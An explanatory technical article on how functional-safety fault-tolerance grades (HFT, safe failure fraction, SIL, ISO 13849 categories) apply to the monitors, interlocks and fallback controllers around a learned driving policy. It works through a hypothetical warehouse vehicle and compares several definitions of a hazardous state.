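# Fault-tolerance classes for the monitors, interlocks and fallbacks around learned controllers

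## Learned controllers and the layers that guard them

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on active protective systems, in which a sensor detects a dangerous situation, a logic unit reacts, and a brake, valve or switch intervenes. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) distinguishes it from passive measures, such as firewalls and safety margins, and from emergency procedures that people carry out. Engineers grade these active systems, and fault-tolerance classes are the grades that depend on how many faults a system can have before it stops protecting people.

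Engineers devised fault-tolerance classes for equipment whose behaviour follows a written specification. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or experience, and its developers cannot predict everything it will do. They therefore surround it with protective layers. A monitor checks at run time whether the controller's inputs, outputs or results are acceptable. An interlock blocks an action or removes power whenever a fixed condition is not met, and a fallback is a simpler controller or action that takes over when a monitor trips. It is less clear what a fault-tolerance class means for these layers.

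### A warehouse vehicle with three layers

A hypothetical warehouse vehicle carries pallets between storage racks and a loading dock, among people on foot. Its top speed, chosen for illustration, is 2 m/s (about 7 km/h, a slow jog). A trained policy (a neural network) drives it by turning camera images and other sensor readings into steering and speed commands.

Nobody can fully verify a learned policy that works from camera images. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why networks that interpret sensor data are hard to verify by the usual methods, and all four apply to such a policy. The network learns from examples, so no complete specification exists to check it against. Engineers struggle to trace an output back to its causes. The range of possible images is too large to test. A network can also produce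 a wrong output with high confidence, so its confidence score is not a reliable warning of errors.

The monitor consists of a laser scanner and a short conventional program. The scanner sweeps a horizontal plane just above the floor and measures the distance to whatever the beam meets. The program compares that distance with the distance the vehicle needs to stop from its present speed, and commands a stop when no margin remains. Ferreira and colleagues describe the same reasoning for a mobile platform in a factory. Its designers start from the objective that the platform must not hit a human and arrive at a comparison of braking distance with laser-measured distance. The method works because the laser signal bears directly on the objective and a slow vehicle in a warehouse can stop for every object. It works badly on a road car, which would hardly be usable if it stopped for every object,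 because a laser alone cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle.

When the monitor commands a stop, a switch disconnects the policy from the actuators and the fallback braking controller takes over. This controller holds the steering angle and slows the vehicle at a fixed rate until it stops. A bare emergency brake would be simpler, but it could throw a pallet off the forks.

The interlock contains no software. A speed switch on the axle acts through a relay on a contactor, a heavy-duty switch in the drive motor's supply line. Above 2 m/s the contactor opens and the motor loses power, whatever the policy commands. The brakes run on a separate circuit and keep working. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), the International Electrotechnical Commission's draft of the definitions in its standard IEC 61508, describes a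 very similar device, in which limit switches cut a motor's power through relays and contactors, as an example of a "low complexity" system. In such a system every component has well-defined failure modes and engineers can completely determine the behaviour under fault conditions, but no one could claim either property for the policy.

The monitor and the fallback both rely on the interlock's speed limit. At a fixed deceleration, braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a vehicle at 3 m/s would need 2.25 times the distance it needs at 2 m/s, which may be more than the scanner covers.

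| Layer | Where it acts | Information it needs | A danger it does not address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor (laser scanner and program) | Input side: it takes its own measurement of the surroundings | Distance to the nearest object, speed, braking performance | A load that juts into the aisle above the scanning plane |
| Fallback braking controller | Output side: it replaces the policy's commands | The stop command, speed, steering angle | A stop command that comes too late |
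| Speed interlock | Power supply of the drive motor | Wheel speed | A collision at 1.5 m/s |

Monitors, interlocks and fallbacks don't need any information about how the policy arrives at its commands, so a developer can retrain the policy without redesigning them. That is much of their appeal, but they may not protect as well after the retraining.

### The vocabulary of functional safety

The equipment under control is whatever can cause the harm, which in this vehicle means the chassis, motor, wheels and load. Lundteigen stresses that it excludes the safety systems, which engineers add after assessing the hazards. The control system makes the equipment run as desired, and here it consists of the policy, its computer and its cameras. Analysts estimate the risk from the equipment and its control system, then compare it with the risk they can accept to find how much the protective layers and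 other measures must reduce it.

IEC 61508, as quoted in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), defines a safety function as one that reaches or keeps a safe state for a specific hazardous event. "Stop before touching a person in the path" is one safety function of the vehicle. It involves the scanner, the program, the switch, the fallback and the brakes, so a single safety function can span two layers. "Cut the drive power above 2 m/s" is a different safety function, which the interlock performs alone.

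A safe state is one in which the risk is acceptable. For the vehicle, this is usually standstill with the brakes on. IEC adds in a note that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. For example, a vehicle parked on the ramp to the loading dock is safe only while the brakes hold.

A demand is an occasion on which a protective layer must act to prevent harm, such as when a worker steps out from between two racks and the policy does not slow down. Lundteigen gives the usual division of protective functions into three modes. Low-demand functions average less than one demand a year, high-demand functions average one or more, and continuous-mode functions run as part of normal operation. In a busy warehouse, the scanner's stop function would almost certainly be high-demand, while the interlock might go years without a demand. The policy helps set the demand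 rate for both. A cautious policy creates few demands, and an update that makes it less cautious can multiply them even if the layers themselves don't change.

A channel is an element or group of elements that independently performs a function. The interlock's speed switch, relay and contactor form one channel. A second set of the same parts, wired so that either set could cut the motor's power, would be a second channel for the same function. The scanner is not a second channel for the interlock because it performs a different function.

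Three more terms describe how things go wrong. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's ability to perform its function. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true one. A failure is the loss of the function. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, describes a chain in which activation turns a fault into an error, propagation turns the error into a failure, and the failure can cause a fault in a larger system. On the vehicle, a worn bearing in the scanner's rotating mirror would be a fault, a distance reading that exceeds the true distance would be an error, and the missing stop command would be a failure of the monitor.

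The definition of failure has widened. The IEC's 1997 draft defined it as the end of a unit's ability to perform a required function, and left unwanted behaviour to a note. The definition that Egawa and Mariani present also includes, in the main text, operation "in any way other than as required". A policy that steers into a rack has lost no ability, so it fails only under the wider definition.

IEC 61508 sorts failures into two kinds by their origin. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation and occur at unpredictable times, but engineers can estimate their rates. For example, the interlock's contactor may wear until its contacts weld shut. Systematic failures have a fixed cause in specification, design, data or procedure, and they recur whenever their triggering conditions do. According to IEC's notes to the definition, repair without modification will usually leave the cause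 in place, and simulating the cause can bring the failure about. If the people who specified the monitor considered only objects that stand on the floor, the scanner will miss every load that juts into the aisle at chest height. Replacing the scanner with an identical unit won't fix this, and anyone can reproduce the failure by putting such a load in the way.

### The family of standards

A functional safety standard sets out how to specify, design, test, operate and modify protective systems so that they work when needed. It also specifies what evidence developers should keep, which matters because authorities can keep a product off the market if its maker cannot show that it is safe. IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard. It organises its requirements into a 16-phase life cycle, from concept to decommissioning, and assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity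 levels (SIL), which express how dependable the function must be.

As Lundteigen recounts, engineers before the 1980s built protective logic from electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they were fit for safety use. They saw software as less transparent than relay wiring, and they worried that its faults could stay hidden until a particular operating condition triggered them and that easy modification would lead to new faults. Industry worked on these objections through the 1990s, and IEC 61508 appeared in 1998. People now raise similar objections to trained networks, but the remedy does not transfer easily, because engineers can review a conventional program line by line against a specification but have no comparable way to review a network's weights.

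The stated purposes of the IEC standard's second edition (2010) are to help committees write standards for particular products and sectors, and to be used directly where no such standard exists. Lundteigen's overview of the family of standards includes these members.

- Machinery has two standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, and users may choose either. ISO 13849 was already in wide use when IEC 62061, which follows IEC 61508 more closely, came out.
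- Process plants use IEC 61511. It addresses plant owners and engineering companies that assemble protective systems from components with a certificate or a documented record of use.
- Road vehicles have ISO 26262.

The warehouse vehicle is a machine that never leaves the building, so its builder would use one of the machinery standards. The laser scanner's maker sells to several industries, so it might certify the scanner directly to IEC 61508.

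Learned controllers have only recently entered this literature. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, distinguishes three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The warehouse vehicle is an example of the second. A third edition of IEC 61508 is in preparation, and IEC (2026) lists a clarification on artificial intelligence among the changes. The final vote on the first part is due to close on 13 November 2026.

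### What the classes count

These classes take their name from hardware fault tolerance, the number of component faults that can occur before a safety function may be lost. This is a sensible measure for a contactor or a speed switch.

A learned controller can fail even when every component works. Suppose a worker in grey overalls kneels beside a grey pallet, a scene that rarely appears in the training data, and the policy keeps the vehicle driving at 2 m/s. The cameras deliver sharp images, the processor computes each step correctly and the motor responds as it should. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, covers such cases by recognising that a system's service can fail either because the system departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A second computer with the same policy would keep the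 vehicle running if the first one broke, but it would also drive towards the worker.

Safety engineers argue that nobody needs to grade the policy, because the layers around it keep the system safe, and those layers are simple and engineers know how to grade them. The argument has merit, since the interlock will cut the power above 2 m/s however good or bad the policy is. But it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the layers respond to every dangerous thing the policy might do, and the interlock already fails to cover a collision at 1.5 m/s. The second is that no single cause defeats several parts of the arrangement together. A pallet in glossy film could produce misleading camera images and deflect the laser beam at the same moment, with no broken component. Counting component faults tests neither assumption, because both concern design and data.

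If a protective layer, or a set of layers, can still perform its safety function after a given number of component faults, what can we conclude about the risk from a controller whose failures come from design and data? The answer depends on which of three things is given the grade.

The learned controller is AI software, which the scope of BSI's draft of the third edition of IEC 61508-1 sorts into three technology classes, roughly by how far engineers can assess it with established methods. The draft covers class I, and it covers class II in combination with a further specification on AI. According to a note, the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs software of any of the three classes. The computer in the warehouse vehicle could therefore be given a SIL even if the policy it runs could not, and a buyer might easily think the computer's SIL applies to the policy.

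A grade can also apply to one layer or, more strictly, to the safety function that the layer performs. The standards handle this case best. A good grade for the interlock means that it will very probably cut the power when the wheels turn too fast. The grade does not measure how often the policy's dangerous acts involve excessive speed.

A warehouse owner wants to know how likely the vehicle is to hurt someone with the policy, scanner, fallback and interlock all in place. The IEC acknowledges in its introduction to the 2010 edition that a safety strategy must consider the total combination of safety-related systems as well as the elements within each one. Grading each layer separately does not give a grade for the combination. If a worker steps in front of the vehicle while it is moving at 1.5 m/s, the interlock does nothing and the fallback does not act until the monitor commands it, so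 the worker's safety depends entirely on the scanner even though the vehicle has three layers.

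## What the fault-tolerance classes measure

The scanner that protects this worker can also break down. IEC 61508 grades how well a protective layer withstands such faults with a number called hardware fault tolerance (HFT), and the machinery standard ISO 13849 uses five categories.

### Hardware fault tolerance

PTQ (2024), a refining industry magazine, explains that an HFT of N means N+1 is the smallest number of faults that could disable the safety function. One fault can blind the vehicle's single scanner, so the scanner has an HFT of 0. Two scanners have an HFT of 1 if either can stop the vehicle alone.

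The HFT depends on how many devices must agree as well as on how many there are. Engineers write "k out of n", or koon, for an arrangement that works as long as at least k of its n channels work. *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a chapter in Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, gives its HFT as n − k. A designer who wants fewer false stops might wire two scanners so that the vehicle stops only when both command it. This 2oo2 arrangement has an HFT of 0, because one blind scanner can prevent the stop.

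Hardware fault tolerance (HFT) counts only dangerous failures. *HFT for Safety Availability, HFTs for Process Availability*, by the safety consultancy Risknowlogy, proposes a separate measure for safe failures, such as a scanner that commands a stop in an empty aisle. A k-out-of-n (koon) arrangement stops the vehicle when k channels command it, so it tolerates up to k − 1 false commands.

| Arrangement of scanners | Dangerous faults it survives (HFT) | False stop commands it absorbs |
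|---|---|---|
| One scanner (1oo1) | 0 | 0 |
| Two scanners, either can stop the vehicle (1oo2) | 1 | 0 |
| Two scanners, both must agree (2oo2) | 0 | 1 |
| Three scanners, two must agree (2oo3) | 1 | 1 |

Engineers determine the HFT separately for each subsystem of a safety function: the sensors, the logic and the parts that act. If the vehicle had two scanners but only one switch to disconnect the policy, a single fault in the switch could still defeat the stop function.

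Many devices also test themselves. The scanner could measure the distance to a fixed target inside its own housing on every sweep, and stop the vehicle if the reading is wrong. *The 5 Advantages of Hardware Fault Tolerance*, an article by the chip maker Analog Devices, cites clause 7.4.4.1.1a of IEC 61508-2 for the rule that such diagnostics do not count towards the HFT. The rule makes sense because a self-test does not restore a faulty scanner's ability to measure distances. The vehicle is safe only if the test detects the fault and the stop follows in time. The standard also gives credit for diagnostics elsewhere, so including them in the HFT would count them twice.

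Some sources have used "fault-tolerant" more broadly. The ILO Encyclopaedia, describing an early draft of the standard, presents a single channel with diagnostics as a limited form of fault-tolerant design. A buyer who reads "fault-tolerant" in a brochure should therefore ask for the hardware fault tolerance (HFT).

### The safe failure fraction and Route 1H

IEC 61508 limits the SIL that a designer can claim for a given HFT. It offers two ways to find the limit, Route 1H and Route 2H. Route 1H starts from the safe failure fraction (SFF), the share of a device's failures that either lead to the safe state or come to light before they do harm:

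SFF = (safe + dangerous detected) / (safe + dangerous detected + dangerous undetected)

Each term is a failure rate per hour. In a safe failure, the scanner stops the vehicle although nothing is in the way. In a dangerous detected failure, the scanner can no longer measure distances, but its self-test detects the fault. In a dangerous undetected failure, the scanner can't measure distances and the self-test misses the fault, so nobody knows until someone tests the scanner or steps in front of the vehicle.

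Lundteigen describes two restrictions on which failures count. A detected failure counts only if it forces the system into the safe state, or if someone can resolve it quickly compared with the time available to respond to a hazardous event. A safe failure counts only if it brings about the safe state, so a burnt-out status lamp on the scanner doesn't count, and a manufacturer cannot improve the fraction by adding parts whose failure has no effect.

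The limit also depends on how well engineers understand the device. A type A element has well-defined failure modes, completely predictable behaviour under fault conditions, and enough dependable failure data to support its claimed rates. An element that lacks any one of these is type B. Lundteigen's rule of thumb puts switches, valves and electromechanical devices without programmed logic in type A, and most controllers and smart sensors in type B. By that rule, the parts of the vehicle's speed interlock are type A and the scanner is type B.

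For type B elements, Route 1H gives these highest claimable levels.

| SFF | HFT 0 | HFT 1 | HFT 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | No claim allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Type A elements mostly qualify for one SIL higher than type B elements. For example, a single type A device with an SFF below 60% qualifies for SIL 1, but a single type B device with the same SFF doesn't qualify for any SIL.

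Suppose the scanner has 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ safe failures, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous detected failures and 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures per hour. Its SFF is then (2.0 + 2.5) / (2.0 + 2.5 + 0.5), or exactly 90%. A designer can claim up to SIL 2 for one scanner and up to SIL 3 for two scanners in a 1oo2 arrangement.

The scanner only just reaches its row of the table, helped by its false stops. If it made half as many, its SFF would fall to 3.5 / 4.0, or 87.5%, and one scanner would qualify for only SIL 1, even though it would go blind as often as before. A high SFF is therefore weak evidence of a low rate of dangerous failures, and designers have to show separately that the rate is low.

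Analog Devices' *When Two Isn't Better Than One* lists three main requirements in IEC 61508: a low enough rate of dangerous failures, freedom from design errors, and a minimum SFF and HFT. The minimum SFF and HFT apply even if the calculated failure rate is low enough. Lundteigen explains that industry wanted to limit reliance on the calculations, since an optimistic failure rate can make too simple a design look adequate. *Concepts and Requirements* adds that the calculation may leave things out or use the wrong model. A second scanner, for example, helps if an engineer has underestimated a scanner's failure rate by a factor of ten.

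Route 1H will probably remain in the next edition of IEC 61508. The draft third edition of IEC 61508-2 (IEC, 2025) keeps separate tables for type A and type B elements. IEC (2026) lists new requirements on diagnostic functions and common cause failures among the changes.

### The failure-rate bands

Each SIL also has a band of permitted failure rates. High-demand and continuous functions use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). Low-demand functions use the average probability of failure on demand (PFD).

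| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | Probability of failure on demand (PFD) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ |

The scanner's stop function is high-demand, so the PFH column applies. If the self-test catches the detected failures in time, only the undetected ones remain, at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This rate is within the SIL 2 band and agrees with the limit from Route 1H. It equals one failure in 2 million hours, or about 228 years of continuous running. In a fleet of 100 vehicles running continuously, a scanner would fail undetected about every 2.3 years.

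The rate depends on the speed of the self-test. Analog Devices explains that with an HFT of 0, the diagnostics must either bring the system to its safe state before harm can occur or run at least 100 times as often as demands arrive. If the scanner's self-test did neither, the detected failures would count too, and the total would be 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. The learned policy affects the grade of this layer, which contains no learning, by changing how often demands arrive. If demands came every ten minutes, a scanner that relied on the 100-times rule would need a test every six seconds. If a policy update doubled the demand rate, it would need one every three seconds.

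A second scanner allows less frequent testing, and some sources that Analog Devices mentions accept a test once a year for SIL 2 or once a month for SIL 3. The second scanner also lowers the failure rate. Analog Devices takes a channel that fails at the scanner's rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and assumes that 10% of failures affect both channels at once (the beta factor). Two such channels fail together at about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which meets the SIL 3 limit.

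The bands apply to a whole safety function, so the scanner's failure rate is added to those of the other parts that help stop the vehicle for a person. A single scanner accounts for half of the 10⁻⁶ failures per hour that SIL 2 allows, and the combined rate of the other parts must stay within the remaining half.

### Route 2H

Route 2H does not use the SFF or the type of element. It sets a minimum HFT for each SIL: 0 for SIL 1, 1 for SIL 3 and 2 for SIL 4. For SIL 2, the minimum is 0 if demands are rare and 1 if they are frequent.

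The manufacturer must justify this simplicity with failure data from similar devices in similar surroundings. The standards community has not agreed how much data is enough. Lundteigen reports that Exida, a certification company, suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications, which 1,000 devices would take about 3.4 years to collect. The failure calculation must also allow for uncertainty in the data, for example by showing that the result meets its target with 90% confidence. A software or hardware upgrade can invalidate the accumulated data.

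Route 2H can be more lenient or stricter than Route 1H. In Lundteigen's example from a process plant, a type B pressure transmitter with an SFF of 85% must reach SIL 2 for a low-demand function. Route 1H requires two transmitters and Route 2H only one. Demands on the scanner are frequent, so for SIL 2 it needs one channel under Route 1H and two under Route 2H. The same device can therefore have different claimable levels under a single standard, depending on the route.

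### Categories and performance levels in ISO 13849

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level (PL) a, the lowest, to PL e. To choose the level a machine needs, its designers consider how badly a hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could avoid the harm. The achieved level depends partly on each subsystem's category, which describes the subsystem's structure and behaviour under faults. *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System* (Wen and Tan, 2026) summarises the five categories.

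| Category | Main requirement | What one fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| B | Basic safety principles | Disable the safety function |
| 1 | Category B, plus well-tried components and principles | Disable the function, though such a fault is less likely |
| 2 | Periodic tests of the channel | Disable the function until a test reveals the fault |
| 3 | Redundant structure, with detection of some faults | No loss of the function, but undetected faults can accumulate until it fails |
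| 4 | Redundant structure, with stronger diagnostics | No loss of the function, and the design also deals with accumulated faults |

The vehicle's interlock is a single channel. With well-tried components it could belong in Category 1, but a contactor that welds shut would still disable it. In IEC's terms, a single channel in Category B, 1 or 2 has a hardware fault tolerance (HFT) of 0, and a two-channel structure in Category 3 or 4 has an HFT of 1. The categories also cover things HFT does not, such as whether a fault is detected before a second one occurs.

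Designers need the mean time to dangerous failure of each channel (MTTF_D) and the diagnostic coverage to get from a category to a performance level. If the dangerous failure rate is constant, the MTTF_D is 1 divided by that rate. ISO 13849-1 rates an MTTF_D of 3 to 10 years as low, 10 to 30 as medium and 30 to 100 as high. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect, and coverage from 90% to just under 99% is rated medium. Categories 2, 3 and 4 also require measures against common cause failures, which designers score on a checklist with a pass mark of 65 points.

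The scanner's dangerous failures, detected and undetected, total 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That gives an MTTF_D of about 333,000 hours, or 38 years, which counts as high. Its diagnostic coverage is 2.5 / 3.0, or 83%, which counts as low. Diagnostic coverage is below the SFF of 90% because it excludes false stops. Under the standard's simplified procedure, two such scanners in Category 3 reach PL d if they pass the common cause checklist. One scanner with periodic tests, in Category 2, reaches PL c.

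PL d covers the same range of failure rates as SIL 2, so the pair gets a lower grade here than the SIL 3 that Route 1H would allow. The two standards combine similar information by different rules, so a rating of "SIL 3" or "PL d" is hard to interpret without knowing which standard and method produced it.

Wen and Tan worked through the whole procedure for an emergency stop intended for autonomous vehicles. They put two different processors on one chip, and each read the stop button independently and checked the other's status. They estimated diagnostic coverage at 96% and 93%, MTTF_D at the standard's cap of 100 years, and the common cause score at 80. With a Category 3 structure, these values gave PL d. Wen and Tan also injected faults to check that the diagnostics responded. The prototype's outputs drove only indicator lamps, so the result supports the design's logic more than its ability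 to stop a vehicle.

### Stopping safely and staying in operation

ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from the German electrical manufacturers' association, repeats IEC's definition of fault tolerance as the ability to keep performing a required function despite faults or errors. The number of faults a system tolerates therefore depends on which function is required. Two scanners in a 1oo2 arrangement tolerate one fault if the function is stopping for people, but none if it is moving pallets, because a conventional safety system stops the vehicle as soon as it detects a fault in either scanner.

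Engineers call a system fail-safe if it goes to a safe state after a fault, and fail-operational if it continues to work. Most machinery is fail-safe and usually reaches its safe state by removing the energy. ZVEI warns against this where losing energy would itself be dangerous, for instance where a clamp would release a tool. The vehicle has a milder version of this problem because an abrupt stop could throw off its load, so the fallback controller must keep working until the vehicle has stopped.

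Categories 3 and 4 do not make a machine fail-operational. ZVEI notes that they require a machine to detect a fault only by the next demand, so it may run for a long time with an unnoticed fault. ZVEI distinguishes this from a fault-tolerant system, which can continue after detecting a potentially dangerous failure because it can also assess how serious the failure is. A warehouse owner who buys a Category 3 stop function to avoid interruptions may be disappointed, because a second channel adds parts that can fail and stop the vehicle.

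Between full operation and standstill there is degraded operation, in which a machine runs on within set limits after a fault. ZVEI proposes it partly because needless stops tempt people to tamper with safety devices. A component that ZVEI calls the decision-maker evaluates the fault and chooses between degraded operation and a safe stop. ZVEI describes three forms, here applied to a vehicle that has lost one of its two scanners:

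- The vehicle continues normally for a limited time. ZVEI puts the limit for current systems at up to a week, and a second fault must stop the machine immediately.
- The vehicle continues without a time limit while people take extra precautions, such as taping off the aisle.
- The vehicle continues without a time limit under an additional safety function, such as a creep speed. At half the speed its braking distance would be a quarter as long.

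All three are for random component failures. ZVEI treats systematic and common cause failures as always intolerable, and requires a high degree of certainty that a random component failure is the only cause before a machine may continue. This excludes most of what can go wrong with a learned policy. If the monitor stops the vehicle because the policy was driving towards a worker, there may be no broken component for the decision-maker to find, and no evidence that the policy will behave better at creep speed.

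### What the classes assume

Both standards treat a system as a set of separable components. Lundteigen gives an example of three parallel channels that would individually qualify for SIL 1, SIL 1 and SIL 2. Under Route 1H, the designer takes the highest of these levels and adds the HFT of 2, which gives SIL 4. This addition is reasonable only if a fault in one channel usually leaves the others intact. A neural network has no such channels inside it, because each command depends on a great many weights together and no group of them could take over from the rest.

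Designers must also know how a component can fail and which of those failures are dangerous. The interlock's contactor fails safely if its contacts stick open, which stops the vehicle, and dangerously if they weld shut, which leaves the motor powered. A policy's commands can't be sorted this way, because the same command, such as "Continue at 2 m/s", is correct in an empty aisle and dangerous two metres from a worker. A policy's SFF would therefore depend on the warehouse as well as the policy.

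The calculations need failure rates that engineers can estimate. A manufacturer can test or track thousands of contactors and expect the next one to wear out in much the same way. For systematic failures, IEC states in the introduction to its draft that their probability "cannot in general be quantified". The draft nevertheless lets developers who have met all the standard's requirements claim the target failure rate for a safety function without measuring it. The scanner's rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour covers worn and broken parts but not mistakes in its program, for which IEC 61508 has a separate grade, systematic capability.

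Finally, the classes do not measure whether the safety function is specified correctly. Lundteigen warns that a perfectly reliable device is not safe if it is unfit for its purpose. Adding a second scanner at the same height as the first would raise the HFT to 1, and the pair could qualify for SIL 3, but both would miss a load that juts into the aisle above their scanning plane. ZVEI gives another example, a driverless transport vehicle whose brakes are matched to the range of its person detector. When a pipe bursts, water on the floor lengthens the braking distance beyond that range, so the vehicle cannot stop in time even though the detector and brakes both work.

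## What counts as a hazardous state

A hazardous state is roughly one from which harm can follow. Which states count depends partly on the environment. For example, water on the floor changes how close a vehicle can safely get to a person. Standards committees, hazard analysts and control engineers set the boundary of hazardous states in different places, and its position determines when a monitor acts.

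### A monitor that stops too late

A vehicle needs distance to stop for two reasons. It keeps its full speed while the monitor and fallback react, and then it needs room to brake. For a speed v, a reaction time t and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose the warehouse vehicle takes 0.3 s to react and the fallback slows it at 2 m/s² (both values are illustrative). At 2 m/s it covers 0.6 m before the brakes act and 1.0 m while braking, so it stops in 1.6 m. The designers program the monitor to command a stop at that distance. Then a pipe leaks, and the vehicle can slow at only 1 m/s² on the wet floor. Braking now takes 2.0 m, so the vehicle needs 2.6 m in total to stop.

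| Speed | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, wet | Impact speed if the vehicle uses the dry distance on a wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.55 m | 0.80 m | 0.71 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.01 m | 1.58 m | 1.06 m/s |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.60 m | 2.60 m | 1.41 m/s |

The monitor adjusts its distance threshold to the vehicle's speed, but the threshold is too short at every speed. The vehicle always reaches a standing worker at about 71% of its original speed, with half its kinetic energy. At 2 m/s, braking must begin at least 2.6 m from the worker to prevent a collision, but the threshold is 1.6 m. The vehicle takes half a second to cover the distance between those points, and during that time the monitor classifies the state as safe even though braking can no longer prevent the collision.

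No component is broken, as in ZVEI's burst-pipe example. ZVEI calls this indirect degradation, meaning that the safety function performs as well as before but the risk around it has grown. ZVEI leaves such cases out of its method for running machines with known faults. However, it expects manufacturers to allow for adverse friction, load, ground and gradient, so the monitor's threshold was a design mistake if the designers should have expected water.

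### Hazards in the safety standards

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical edition of the ISO/IEC technical report on AI, repeats the basic definitions in IEC 61508. Harm is injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is one that may result in harm.

The related term *hazardous situation*, a 2013 entry in the IEC's electrotechnical vocabulary, covers any circumstance that exposes people, property, livestock or the environment to at least one hazard. The harm may occur immediately or over time.

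By these definitions, the moving vehicle is a hazard even in an empty warehouse, and a hazardous situation begins when a worker enters its aisle. Such broad definitions suit a risk analysis, in which analysts try not to overlook anything, but they are too broad for a monitor. A worker in the aisle is in a hazardous situation whether 2 m or 20 m from the vehicle, so a monitor that stopped the vehicle in every hazardous situation would stop it whenever anyone was in the aisle.

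Functional safety also restricts which causes count. Burton (2022) explains in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that functional safety standards address hazards caused by random or systematic malfunctions. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses hazards caused by functional insufficiencies or reasonably foreseeable misuse. A functional insufficiency is a limit on what a system can do even when it works as built, and it can stay hidden until a triggering condition exposes it.

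In Burton's account, gaps in the training data leave a trained network with an insufficiency, and a particular input then triggers a wrong output. If no later check compensates for the error, the system acts unsafely. The worker in grey overalls beside the grey pallet is such an input. The wet floor fits the same pattern, even though the monitor contains no learning. The fixed deceleration in its program is the insufficiency, and the water is the triggering condition.

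Burton expresses a safety requirement as a contract:

for every input i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A is a set of assumptions about the operating domain and the rest of the system, M(i) is the system's output, and G is the guarantee that the output must meet. If A includes a dry floor, the vehicle can run into a worker on a wet floor without breaking the contract, because the contract guarantees nothing when its assumptions are false. Developers therefore need separate evidence that the assumptions are valid and remain so in operation, which in the warehouse requires a person or a system to detect water on the floor.

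Nobody can prove such a contract for every possible input, so Burton, following ISO 21448, requires the guarantee to hold with sufficiently high probability when the assumptions hold. This makes the definition usable for complex systems, but the result then depends on how often each triggering condition occurs, which developers know only approximately.

### Hazards as states of a system

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's hazard analysis method, begins with the losses that people want to prevent. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), as quoted in guidance from the open-source software organisation Eclipse, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions. Analysts look for states of the whole system, so neither a wet floor nor a welded contactor is a hazard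 in itself. A suitable hazard for the vehicle would be "the vehicle is closer to a person than the distance it needs to stop".

This definition applies whether or not anything has failed, so it covers both broken brakes and a badly chosen threshold. It also does not depend on how likely the worst case is, but analysts still have to decide what the worst case includes. If it includes a wet floor, 2 m is too close at 2 m/s, even when the floor is dry. If it includes a worker who leaps into the vehicle's path from behind a rack, almost any movement in the aisle is hazardous.

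Control engineers define danger mathematically. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, describe a system by a state x, which for the vehicle would include its distance from the worker and its speed. They define a failure set

L = {x : l(x) ≤ 0}

where l is a function that the designers choose so that it is zero or negative in unacceptable states such as collisions. For the vehicle, L would contain the states in which it touches a person while moving.

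Staying outside L at one moment does not guarantee staying outside it later. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked and lethal at high speed. Engineers therefore also look for the larger set of states from which failure is unavoidable. Cano and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the controller chooses an action and the environment then chooses among its possible results. A computer can find the unavoidable states of a finite game in three steps:

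1. It marks every failure state.
2. It marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. It repeats the second step until it finds no new states to mark.

From any state not marked as hazardous, the controller can avoid failure forever, whatever the environment does within the rules of the game. For the vehicle with its fallback, a state is marked if the distance to a standing worker is less than vt + v²/(2a), where v is the vehicle's speed, t is the delay before braking and a is the braking deceleration. The water reduces a, so more states are marked, and the vehicle can be in a hazardous state at the same speed and distance from the worker that were safe before.

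The definitions give different answers for a vehicle travelling at 2 m/s with a worker standing 2 m in front of it.

| Definition | On a wet floor | On a dry floor |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous situation (IEC vocabulary) | Hazardous | Hazardous, as it would be at 20 m |
| Hazard from a functional insufficiency (ISO 21448) | Hazardous, because water exposes the limits of the braking assumption | Not hazardous on this account |
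| Hazard in STPA | Hazardous | Hazardous if the designers' worst case includes water |
| Failure set | Not yet a failure, because there is no contact | Not a failure |
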